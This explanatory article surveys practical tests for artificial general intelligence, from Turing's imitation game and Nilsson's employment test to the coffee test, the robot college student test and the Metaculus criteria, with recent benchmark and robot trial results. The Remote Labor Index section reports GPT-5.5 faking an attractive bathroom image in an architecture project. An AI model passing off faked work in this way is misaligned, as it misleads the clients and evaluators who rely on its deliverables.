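# Practical tests for artificial general intelligence: the coffee test, the robot college student test, the employment test and the Metaculus criteria

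## From conversation to paid work: the Turing test and Nilsson's employment test, 1950 to 2005

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can handle roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can, rather than one narrow task such as chess or translation. People disagree about the exact definition. Since 1950, several people have tried to avoid this disagreement by proposing a concrete task for a machine to perform, such as holding a conversation, doing a paid job, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen or earning a university degree. In 2020, the forecasting site Metaculus combined several such tasks into the criteria for two much-cited questions about when AGI will arrive.

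Each of these proposals is an operational definition, which replaces an abstract quality with an observable test that a system passes or fails. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collected several of them in 2013 to answer the complaint that AGI is too ill-defined to discuss. MIRI's *What is AGI?* also gives a verbal definition from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel: "the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments using limited computational resources". Two people who accept that definition can still disagree about whether a given program meets it, but with a test they can at least agree on whether the program passed.

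The test may measure the wrong thing. Muehlhauser recalled that in 1958 Allen Newell and colleagues thought a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. Machines overtook the best human players around the end of the 1990s, but those machines could do almost nothing besides play chess.

### Turing's imitation game

The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the oldest of the tests in 1950. He considered the question "can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss, and *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) recounts that he thought it absurd to settle the matter by surveying how people use the words. He replaced the question with a parlour game. A man and a woman sit out of sight of an interrogator, who exchanges typed messages with both to work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Then a machine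 takes the man's part, and the interrogator plays again.

Turing's criterion was whether the interrogator goes wrong as often in the round with the machine as in the round with the man. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the figure often quoted as the pass mark, a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning, comes from a separate prediction about how well machines would play by around 2000. Most later versions drop the man and woman and have a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human. Rapaport concludes that there is no single Turing test, only a family of similar tests with different rules and judges.

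Critics have made two complaints about the game ever since. A machine has to deceive to pass, because one that truthfully called itself a machine would fail however able it was, while the human witness need only be honest. The game also rewards imitation over competence. In the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran a version of the game, a program needed to fake human typing errors to fool the judges, according to the computer scientist Andrew Ng (2026) in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. Other critics, whose objections Cohen (2005) listed in *If Not Turing's Test, Then What?*, thought the test was too behavioural, too dependent on language and out of touch with the physical world.

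Machines can now pass the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, first released in 2025, the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the test with 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. Each interrogator used a split screen to question a person and an AI system for up to five minutes, then chose which one was human. A system as convincing as a person would be chosen in half of its games.

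The language models played under two sets of instructions. One told the model little more than to convince the interrogator in a Turing test that it was human. The other also gave it the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Some games used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a control. If interrogators had failed to spot ELIZA, a score near 50% for the newer systems might have meant only that the interrogators weren't paying attention.

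| System | Persona instructions | Share of games in which interrogators chose it as the human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 | yes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | yes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | no | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | no | 36% |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% |
| GPT-4o | no | 21% |

So interrogators picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human much more often than they picked the real person. In earlier three-party trials with older language models, interrogators identified the machine more than 90% of the time. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA, although Jones and Bergen argue that every program needs instructions of some kind.

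Because five minutes might be too short to expose the machine, Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and compulsory 15-minute games, which had a median of 44 messages. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn by then, and won 59% of its games. LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA fell to 17%. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model also passed another three-party test, in Finland, but cautions that the same model might not pass in other social worlds. None of these was a long adversarial test, in which judges set out to expose the machine. Metaculus had already made such a test a condition in 2020.

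The transcripts support the complaint about imitation. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the better clues that a witness was human. Bergen concludes in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness, and Jones called it "a game about lying for the models". That seems right. Hiding knowledge in order to win is a real skill, but hardly the one Turing had in mind when he imagined interrogators asking about chess and arithmetic.

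### Nilsson's employment test

Nils Nilsson, a Stanford computer scientist and one of the field's early leaders, wanted to test machines' competence without requiring them to imitate people. In a 2005 essay for *AI Magazine*, "Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!", he proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs must be able to perform the jobs that humans ordinarily perform. The measure of progress toward passing is the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

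Nilsson meant jobs of every kind. The long extract in Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* includes his sample of 22 jobs from America's Job Bank, a public listing, among them financial examiner, paralegal, geographer, dishwasher, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. The full list had more than 1,500 entries, according to Nilsson's lecture slides, *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008). He expected colleagues to protest that nobody would ever automate all of these jobs, and he answered by asking what else they thought "human-level" meant, since humans do all of them.

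Nilsson later refined the condition to test whether a job could be automated, regardless of whether anyone had done so. Whether employers replace workers depends on wages, law, custom and other factors besides the machine's ability, and some jobs disappear for unrelated reasons, as buggy-whip making did. The change makes the test a fairer measure of the machine's ability but harder to score, because employment statistics cannot show whether a machine is capable of a job. Someone has to set up a trial for each job and decide what counts as acceptable work.

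A team could in principle pass by writing 1,500 separate programs, one per job. Nilsson argued against this approach. He wanted general-purpose, "educable" systems that would start with a broad but modest set of abilities and then learn, or be taught, any of the thousands of jobs that humans do. This preference suits a test based on human employment, because people learn a job such as paralegal work through training and can retrain when the work dries up. A collection of separate programs could not do a job created after its programmers finished, but an educable system could be taught it. In his lecture, Nilsson traced the idea to Turing, who had suggested building a simple "child programme" and educating it.

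The popular version of the employment test is much weaker than Nilsson's. In 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* described it as a machine performing *an* economically important job at least as well as humans do, which a good enough translation program might achieve. Nilsson measured the share of all jobs that machines could do. When an interviewer later asked him when human-level AI would arrive, he defined it as machines being able to do around 80% of jobs and gave even odds of reaching that level by 2050.

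Muehlhauser, who leaned towards Nilsson's test as his own working definition, suggested drawing up a fixed list of economically important jobs, writing a vocational exam for each, and counting how many a machine passes. For a truck driver, this could be the written and driving exams for an American commercial licence. He admitted that this was a bit "unfair", since he doubted that any single human could pass the exams for a long list of jobs. But he argued that an unusually skilled person might pass nearly all of them after a lifetime of training in each skill, and that an AGI, with its near-perfect memory and no need for sleep, could presumably train itself much faster.

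A different problem worries me­n and women who design such exams less than it should.

Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, warns that tests designed to tell people apart, or to judge a person's fitness for a role, can mislead when the candidate is an AI. Designers of licensing exams write for human candidates, so they can safely leave out whatever every applicant can already do. An AI may know all the rules but lack an ability so basic that no examiner thought to test it.

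### What counts as a fraction of the jobs

Nilsson's score also depends on the unit of counting. For example, a hypothetical economy has 100 workers in four occupations, each consisting of ten equally long tasks.

| Occupation | Workers | Tasks the machine can do, out of ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proofreader | 5 | 10 |
| Paralegal | 15 | 10 |
| Home health aide | 30 | 4 |
| Housekeeping cleaner | 50 | 2 |

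The machine can do two of the four occupations completely, so it scores 50% by occupation. Those two employ 20 of the 100 workers, so it scores 20% by worker. It can do 26 of the 40 tasks, so it scores 65% by task, or 42% if each task is weighted by the number of people who do it. A second machine that could do nine out of ten tasks in every occupation would score 90% by task but zero by occupation and by worker, because every job would still need a person for something.

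Nilsson's list of job titles suggests counting by occupation. Measuring by money would give yet another result. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds that benchmarks for AI agents neglect management and legal work, which is highly digitised and accounts for a disproportionate share of capital.

### Grading AI on paid work

Nobody has run the employment test in full, but since 2025 several groups have graded AI systems on work that people do for pay. All of these groups count tasks or projects.

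OpenAI's benchmark GDPval draws its tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the work, and experts compare a model's product with a professional's without knowing which is which. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of the time were approaching the experts in quality. The tasks are short. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) puts the median at 2.34 hours of expert time, with a single reference file. GDPval samples pieces of work from its occupations, whereas Nilsson asked for whole jobs from a list of more than 1,500.

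The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, tests AI on larger pieces of work. It uses 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human evaluators decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as what a professional delivered. The median project takes a professional about 11.5 hours and pays $200, according to Scale AI. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the benchmark and reported that the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or about 38 of the 240, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

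That update also shows why grading is hard to automate. An automated judge tuned on older models scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.25%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. Surprisingly, projects that took people longer were no harder for the AI, so the length of a job is a poor guide to whether a machine can do it.

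Agents' Last Exam, led from the University of California, Berkeley, covers the widest range of work. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, gathered 1,490 task instances in 55 fields from projects that had taken experts days or weeks. In June 2026 the strongest system, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex software, passed under half of the easiest tier and under 10% of the hardest, where the average across systems was below 1%. In September OpenAI claimed the state of the art on the exam for a newer model in its *GPT-6 Astra* announcement. The exam falls short of Nilsson's standard in two ways. It leaves out sectors whose core work is not digital, and it admits only tasks with a checkable result. "Design an RPG game with monsters" was too open-ended to qualify, although clients pay for such work.

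All three benchmarks give the machine a clear assignment. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews GDPval and the Remote Labor Index and concludes that their tasks are so self-contained that even high scores would not imply that AI could take over a digital profession from end to end. Brand and Burnham's employer, the research group Epoch AI, has since tested models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, where the model has to gather the context itself. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Hong's follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a November 2026 test of six models, including the two newest, none of which met the standard that Epoch sets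 for an employee. Epoch is one small organisation with exacting standards, but its tests come closer to Nilsson's question than freelance briefs do.

Nilsson's requirement that the system be educable gets less attention. In most benchmarks, systems start each task without experience from earlier ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) instead links professional assignments so that experience from one can help with the next.

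Learning on the job is also central to the Turing-AGI test, which Ng proposed in January 2026. The candidate, either an AI or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access, a browser and video-call software. A judge designs an experience lasting several days and does not reveal it beforehand. The candidate might train as a call-centre operator and then take calls while receiving feedback. The AI passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

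Ng's proposal keeps the best feature of Turing's game, a judge who is free to probe anything, without requiring the machine to pretend to be human. Ng's main objection to ordinary benchmarks is that developers can tune a model to a published set of questions, which they cannot do when the judge invents the task. But a pass would cover only the work that one judge chose. Ng gives no number of judges or jobs, so the test does not yield a fraction like the one Nilsson wanted, and a lenient judge who chose an easy job could declare a weak system to be AGI.

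The Turing-AGI test also takes place entirely on a computer, as do the benchmarks. Of the 22 jobs in Nilsson's sample, at least eight are mainly manual, including dishwasher, farm worker, small engine repairer and hand packer. An AI could get full marks on the Turing-AGI test and on benchmarks such as GDPval and still be unable to do any of these manual jobs.

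## Coffee and college: tests for robots, 2007 to 2013

Computer-based tests leave out manual jobs, which need a body as well as a mind. The best-known test of both is making coffee in a stranger's house.

The coffee test is based on a prediction by Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak, who is usually credited with the test itself. In a *PC World* interview of 19 July 2007, he said that no robot would ever manage to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee there. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote about AI and nanotechnology, turned the prediction into a test with rules and named it the Wozniak test. He proposed it in October 2009 at the AGI Roadmap meeting, a workshop that Ben Goertzel and Itamar Arel organised at the University of Tennessee. The short wording now quoted as "the coffee test" dates from 2012, and MIRI attributes it to Goertzel and his co-authors.

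Wozniak later sounded more hopeful. At a Chicago trade show in 2015 he challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house, as Weber (2015) reported in *What Does 'The Woz' Want?*

### What the robot has to do

Hall set out the test in Foresight's *AGI Roadmap meeting*:

1. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. It has to find the doorbell or knocker, or simply knock.
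2. When the householder answers, the robot explains itself and enters once invited.
3. It finds the kitchen, then the coffee and the equipment.
4. It makes coffee to the householder's taste.
5. It serves the coffee in another room.

The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's developers and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask questions, and must do so to learn how the householder takes their coffee, but nobody may help it physically.

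Hall called this a *pons asinorum* ("bridge of asses") for AGI with a body, after the old nickname for an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past. The workshop participants' paper, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012), reprinted his description almost unchanged but called the test the equivalent of a Turing test for embodied AGI. That is a much bigger claim than calling it an early hurdle. Hall's comparison is easier to defend, since he also guessed that a 10-year-old could pass in the vast majority of homes after a week of practice.

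The 2012 paper also lists situations the robot should be able to handle. The robot must follow a gesture towards the kitchen and avoid bumping into people, furniture or pets. It must respond sensibly if it has knocked on the wrong door, or if nobody wants it inside. It should also cope with incomplete equipment, which takes some grasp of physics, such as knowing that a drip pot still works without its top but a percolator doesn't.

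The popular version is looser than Hall's. The robot must "go into an average American house and figure out how to make coffee", which includes identifying the machine, working out the buttons and finding the coffee in a cabinet. The kitchen is still unfamiliar, but this version omits the householder, the doorbell, the conversation, the other room and the ban on physical help. A robot that silently brewed one bad cup in an empty house could pass it and fail Hall's.

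Neither version sets a time limit, a number of homes or a required success rate. Hall's remark about the 10-year-old suggests that he had most homes in mind, but a company could film a robot's one success in twenty attempts and say it had made coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.

### Hall's argument from cost

Hall admitted that programmers could write most of the necessary skills by hand, for instance by giving the robot a database of every coffeemaker ever manufactured. But they would also have to program movements for each machine, every kitchen layout and every kind of coffee container. It would be much cheaper, he joked, to build a coffeemaker into the robot. The only economical approach was therefore a robot with general learning skills, which could learn to make coffee or do any similar chore. Adams and colleagues repeated the argument, without the joke, to explain why the test would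 be hard to cheat on.

Hall was right about hand-coding. Developers of household robots now train neural networks on large amounts of recorded or simulated behaviour. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, announced a partnership with Brookfield, which owns over 100,000 homes, to build a huge training dataset. Figure says that it has committed $3.5 billion of computing power to training and that Index, its dataset of human behaviour, now grows by about 35 minutes of experience every second, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, a report by Tencent's technology desk (腾讯科技). At that rate, Index gains about 40 years of human experience in a week, the time Hall's 10-year-old would need to learn to make coffee.

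The second half of his argument looks weaker. Hall inferred that a coffee-making robot must be a general learner because nobody could afford the alternative. But a rich company can now afford a middle course, training a robot on an enormous amount of general data and then separately for each chore. Such a robot might make coffee in any home but be unable to learn ironing from a week of demonstrations.

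Muehlhauser described a similar surprise with cars. He wrote that if he had been an AI scientist in the 1960s, he might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI. Google built one partly by mapping almost every American road in high precision beforehand. *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparable shortcut in robotics, a humanoid system trained and tested only in rooms its developers had already scanned. Testing a robot in an unfamiliar house prevents developers from scanning the rooms first, but they could still train the robot separately for each chore.

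### How close robots are in late 2026

No one seems to have publicly reported running Hall's full protocol. The closest trials test robots in unfamiliar homes, but on other chores.

In September 2026, Figure tested its neural network Helix 2.5 in 30 homes it had rented in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots had never entered these homes, and Figure collected no training data in them. Figure's chief executive, Adcock (2026), called working in unseen places "the holy grail for robotics". The robots' chores were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels.

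To tidy the living room, a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys, and no chore earned partial credit. If a person stepped in even once for safety, the trial counted as a failure. The robots succeeded in 237 of 420 trials (56%), and the evaluation was blind, according to the Chinese technology site 爱范儿 in *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

For comparison, Figure trained a second network on the same examples of the three chores but without the general data in Index. It succeeded in only 9% of trials. No chore in the evaluation made up more than 1.9% of the Index data, so most of the gain probably came from broad experience rather than practice at these chores. This is good evidence for Hall's idea that general learning would help. Still, Figure had trained the robots on all three chores in other places, so only the homes, towels and toys were new.

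The numbers come from Figure, and some competitors doubt them. The Chinese outlet GeekPark reported in a headline that peers say the model does not generalise at all (极客公园, *Figure AI 宣称找到了机器人版 scaling law，同行却说它其实根本不会泛化*, 2026). Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics remains unsolved (Salvador, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, 2026). Robots have only recently managed to fold towels, and DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, ranks folding a single towel among the trickiest tasks robots have tackled.

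Apple's HALO system, which Hu and colleagues describe, is more reliable at simpler tasks. Apple trained it entirely in simulation, on about 300 hours of movement in 1,000 computer-generated rooms, then ran it on a modified humanoid robot in six real interiors that nobody had scanned. The robot attempted each of six tasks ten times in each interior.

| Robot | Tasks | Success rate | Human help | Source of the figures |
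| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Figure, with Helix 2.5 | Tidy a living room, make a bed, fold towels | 56% of 420 trials in 30 unfamiliar homes | None allowed | Figure |
| Apple's HALO | Walk to an object, sit, pass a half-open door, crouch, crawl, push a box | 91% of 360 trials in six unfamiliar interiors | None | Apple |
| Apple's HALO | Two or three of these tasks in a row | 70% of 30 trials in one unfamiliar interior | None | Apple |

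HALO trained only in living rooms, offices and bedrooms, and has never practised in a kitchen, even in simulation. It also has no sense of touch, so it loses track of an object that its camera can't see, which would be a serious handicap when pouring hot water.

The drop from 91% to 70% matters for the coffee test, which is a long chain of tasks. If Hall's protocol had eight independent steps and a robot managed each one 91% of the time, it would complete the whole test in about 47% of homes. HALO's results suggest that the real rate would be lower, because a robot can finish one step in a bad position to start the next. In simulation, a robot went through a door and then walked to a named object in 71% of trials, compared with the 89% expected from its success rates on the separate tasks.

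### Knowing what to do and being able to do it

Making coffee requires both knowing what to do next and being able to move a body. One way to separate these abilities is to give a language model video of a kitchen from a phone camera and have a person carry out only its instructions. If the coffee turns out well, the instructions were right about where to look, which button to press and when to ask about milk. The person also contributes skills that the instructions don't cover, such as adjusting their grip on a wet cup and stopping the pour before it overflows. The experiment tests the model's knowledge of coffee-making, but the attempt fails under Hall's rules because a person did all the physical work.

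Teleoperation, in which a person controls a robot remotely, separates the two abilities the other way round, because the person knows what to do and the robot only has to do it. Tau Robotics, a San Francisco startup, sends humanoid robots to clean homes for $30 an hour, and a person operates each robot from a central location (Maxam, 2026, *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*). The company opened its pilot to 1,000 households, and the chores include vacuuming, cleaning kitchen counters and taking out the trash (CBS News, *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

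A reporter from *MIT Technology Review* booked two visits, which Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises. On the first, the robot struggled on the front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau's cofounder blamed the stalls on heat, which had shut down the remote operator's equipment. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. So even with a person making the decisions, this robot would have had trouble with Hall's test. Tau says its robots can already vacuum and mop without human help, and it uses data from the cleanings to train more independent robots.

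Another company, 1X, is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called NEO. Salvador reports that it will arrive with basic autonomy, and that owners can schedule an expert to supervise it remotely during unfamiliar or complicated tasks. Because that help would be useful in a stranger's kitchen, a NEO that made coffee there would prove little unless 1X showed that nobody had been steering it.

HALO's failures also suggest that the body is the problem. A vision-language model, which interprets images and text, breaks each request into steps. Hu and colleagues found this part robust on sequences of two or three tasks. In the longest sequence, the robot had to crouch under an obstacle, walk to a box and push it, and it failed in five of ten trials. In three of those failures, it came out of the crouch with its head turned away from the box and never found it.

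### The robot college student test

In 2012 Goertzel also proposed a much longer test. He would accept that AGI existed once a robot could enrol in a human university, take classes "in the same way as humans" and get its degree.

Making a cup of coffee takes a few minutes and is something a child can learn, whereas a degree takes years. The student has to keep learning throughout and use first-year material in the third year. The subjects vary, and the work ranges from essays to laboratory experiments. The student also has to follow seminars, work with others on group projects and ask for help when stuck.

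Passing the exams is only a small part of this. Language models already pass many university exams, but an exam samples what a student knows on one day. Examiners can reasonably assume that a human student who passes learned the material during the course. A language model may have learned the textbook before term began, in which case its marks are weak evidence that it can learn from teaching. The marks also don't show whether it could manage three years of deadlines without someone giving it each assignment.

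Adams and colleagues described a high-school version that would measure some of what exams miss. An AI joins a real class as an avatar on a big screen. It starts with a few basic concepts and must work through the textbook from simple problems to advanced ones. Assessors look at its answers and at how it approaches problems, using its interactions with the teacher and students. They survey the other students about it and might measure whether its presence affects how much those students learn. But the AI has no physical body in this version. It receives its surroundings as ready-made symbols, and hidden staff may even do the speech recognition for it.

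Goertzel's short statement doesn't settle whether an online degree would count. Many people now study online, so a program that did the same would arguably be taking classes as humans do, without a body or much social contact. An arts university in Vienna has reportedly admitted an AI as a student. Admission meets only the first of Goertzel's three conditions, and it depends on the university's rules as much as on the applicant's ability. To meet the other two, the AI would have to attend and complete the course without its makers doing the work.

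### Many tests or one

Besides the coffee and college tests, the 2012 paper included scenarios such as learning unfamiliar video games, attending a preschool, working through the grade-school reading curriculum, and retelling a story as a film or a film as a story. Adams and colleagues listed 14 broad areas of human competence, from perception and memory to social interaction and building things. They argued that researchers who choose a single environment tend to choose tasks that suit it and overlook the rest. A single contest would also favour some approaches to AI over others, because its organisers would have to choose which abilities to test first.

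A long list of tasks is open to the same shortcut as Nilsson's list of jobs, because a team could write a narrow program for each task and add a switch to choose between them. Adams and colleagues acknowledged this, but answered that many of the tasks involve learning, so even the narrow programs would need to learn a good deal. They preferred a challenge made up of a few dozen related tasks in a setting that the developers could not know in advance, such as an arbitrary preschool. On their rough scale, a system that did well in half of the competence areas, across several scenarios, would be very substantial progress, and one that did well in 90% would be close to the goal. The scale counts every area equally, though, so a robot that lacked only the ability to handle objects would score above 90% and still be unable to make coffee.

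Muehlhauser, writing in 2013, put four tests in what he called their apparent order of difficulty:

1. the Turing test
2. the coffee test
3. the robot college student test
4. Nilsson's employment test

He was right that AI would pass a Turing test before the other tests, although he had in mind a harder version than the text-only ones GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 have passed. His would last 30 minutes and include sound and images.

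Since then, AI has not progressed in Muehlhauser's order. Language models pass exams and complete some freelance projects, which are parts of the college and employment tests, but no robot is known to have passed the coffee test in Hall's form. The ranking may still hold for the complete tests. A robot that could live as a student for three years could presumably make coffee, and a machine would need to make coffee to do Nilsson's full list of jobs. The tests mix intellectual and physical work, which Muehlhauser's list does not separate, and AI has advanced much faster on the intellectual part.

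Adams and colleagues had allowed for this. They arranged their scenarios by the stages of human development, from infancy to adulthood, but did not prescribe the order in which a machine should acquire its abilities. They noted that some researchers wanted to start with perception and movement, as babies do, while others would start with language and reasoning and add physical abilities later.

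## The two Metaculus questions of 2020: what they require and what has been met

Adams and colleagues wanted one system to handle a few dozen related tasks. In 2020, Metaculus users wrote two questions along similar lines. Each lists only four tasks and asks when a single AI system will be able to do all of them.

Anyone can join Metaculus and make forecasts. When a question asks for a date, each forecaster spreads probability over the possible dates, and the site combines the answers into a community prediction, usually quoted as a median with a range. Metaculus uses written resolution criteria to determine when and how to settle the question, then scores forecasters on their accuracy. Forecasters therefore earn points for predicting when a system will meet those criteria, even if they define AGI differently.

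### The "weakly general AI" question

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who cofounded Metaculus, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* on 18 January 2020 under the user name Anthony. A copy of the full text from March 2023 survives as Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020). It sets these four tasks:

| Task | What the system must do | Standing in December 2026 |
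| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing test | Reliably pass a test of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | No known test with informed, adversarial judges |
| Winograd schemas | Score at least 90% on a robust set, such as WinoGrande | Met by a specialised model; very likely within reach of general ones |
| SAT mathematics | Reach the 75th percentile of that year's students (600 points in 2016) on the full mathematics section of an exam from about 2015 to 2020, using only images of the pages | Score reached in 2023; other conditions unconfirmed |
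| Montezuma's Revenge | Learn the Atari game from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms in the equivalent of under 100 hours of real-time play | No confirmed pass |

The text describes all four tasks as easy for a typical college-educated human. That is odd for the SAT task, which requires a 75th-percentile score, because about three-quarters of the students who take the test score lower.

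A public demonstration can settle the question, and so can a "confident credible statement by its developers" that a system meets the criteria. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is the day someone first described the system and its abilities in public, even if the vote comes much later.

People have quoted this question in different versions. One version defines the target as "an artificial general intelligence", while the 2023 copy says only "AI system". The 2023 copy also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit missing from another version. This limit makes a pass very hard for an outsider to confirm, because language models train on vast amounts of web text, which probably includes many SAT papers, and AI companies rarely disclose exactly what is in it.

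### The silver Turing test

Hugh Loebner, an American business owner, founded the Loebner Prize around 1990. It included two large awards that nobody ever won. According to the International Herald Tribune (2001), it offered a gold medal and $100,000 for a program that could look, sound and converse like a person, and a silver medal and $25,000 for one that fooled half the judges in text. Each year the most humanlike program received a smaller prize.

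*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 blog post, reconstructs the 2018 final. In each of four 25-minute rounds, each of the four judges questioned one program and one person. The contest ran for the last time in 2019, without judges.

Even the pass mark is uncertain. One former judge wrote in *Who's there?* that a program had to convince three of the four judges, not two. If a program imitated people so well that each judge could only guess, it would fool at least two judges 69% of the time (11 of 16 equally likely outcomes), but at least three only 31% of the time (5 of 16). A perfect imitation would therefore often miss the medal by chance, so it is unclear what "reliably" passing such a contest would mean.

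Metaculus's moderators read the ambiguous clause as requiring an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because transcripts of the Loebner contest showed judges putting Winograd schemas to the chatbots. Under that reading, the victories of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 don't qualify, because the judges were ordinary participants and the games were shorter than a Loebner round.

According to the blog post, this clause is the hardest of the four because it is the only adversarial one. A judge, unlike a fixed exam, can find a weak point and keep pressing on it. By the post's account, two minutes of questioning was usually enough to expose the chatbots of 2023. Newer chatbots are harder to expose, but the point about adaptive judges still holds, because a system could handle most people's questions and still have one flaw that an expert knows how to find.

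Related questions on Metaculus have not settled this. *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) was resolved in March 2025 as "Ambiguous", a label for questions that the site cannot settle cleanly. By December 2024, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* had closed to new forecasts and was awaiting a decision. Its 791 forecasters collectively gave a pass a 60% chance, but the final outcome is unclear.

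### Winograd schemas and the SAT

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that could refer to either of two things. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big," "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", "it" refers to the suitcase. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know something about putting objects into containers. Random guessing scores 50%. WinoGrande is a collection of about 44,000 problems in this style, filtered to remove those that a program could solve from word associations alone.

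In February 2026, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who writes about AI, counted three of the four tasks as done. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reports that he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the Atari game.

The credit given for the Winograd criterion looks too generous. OpenAI reported in 2020 that GPT-3 scored just under 90% on the original Winograd schemas and at most 78% on WinoGrande. GPT-4 reached 87.5% on WinoGrande in 2023, only 2.5 percentage points short of 90%. Google's ST-MoE had passed 90% the year before, but only after training specifically on the data set. Current general-purpose models are far stronger than GPT-4 and would very probably pass too.

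Mollick has better grounds for counting the SAT condition as met. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 in SAT mathematics, well above the 600 in the question. However, OpenAI did not test it on images of the exam pages alone, or show that its training data contained fewer than ten exams. A laboratory could now easily meet the image condition by testing a model on photographs of an old paper. To show that it had met the limit on training data, where it applies, a developer would have to search its own data and publish the result.

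### Montezuma's Revenge

In this game from 1984, the player guides an explorer through an underground pyramid, climbing ladders, avoiding skulls and collecting keys. Mistakes are usually fatal, and points are rare. A program that learns by trial and error needs occasional rewards to learn which moves work, but here it must make a long series of correct moves before it gets one. DeepMind's DQN, a game-playing system from 2015, scored zero on this game after practising it for about 38 days of playing time. The question allows 100 hours, or just over four days.

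The closest known attempt by a general-purpose model came in September 2026, when Joey Krug ran GPT-6 Astra on the game. The run paused while the model thought, and it stopped at level 3. Each level contains a pyramid of 24 rooms, but a player can finish a level without entering every room, so reaching level 3 doesn't prove that Astra explored all 24. Metaculus does not appear to have ruled on the run.

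A ruling would have to settle several points that the clause leaves open:

- **Time.** The clause mentions the "equivalent" of real-time play, which suggests counting only the time when the game is moving. Suppose a model thinks for ten seconds before each move and each move lasts a quarter of a second. After 36,000 moves, 100 hours have passed on the wall clock but the game has run for only two and a half.
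- **Learning.** The system must "learn" the game. A language model has probably read descriptions and walkthroughs of it, and the clause doesn't limit this kind of training data as it does for the SAT.
- **Input.** The system may use only what is on the screen. The harness, the software that connects a model to the game, could break this rule by also supplying the explorer's position or a map.
- **Exploration.** The clause doesn't specify whether all 24 rooms must come in a single game, or whether a system can collect them over many attempts.

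The harness can greatly change a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on a set of unfamiliar interactive games with a standard harness that let it carry forward its own notes. The same model scored 99.9% with a harness that preserved more of its reasoning between requests. An evaluator who tried only the standard harness could have concluded that Astra couldn't learn a third of the games.

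Astra also did well on those games by human standards, using fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* (Tom's Hardware) reports that it also finished *Portal*, a three-dimensional puzzle game, for $571 in computing fees. Progress has been quick. In *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a blogger tested the first version of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator on a much simpler game. The agent couldn't detect that it was moving up a ladder, and it finished only after the blogger told it to keep pressing "up".

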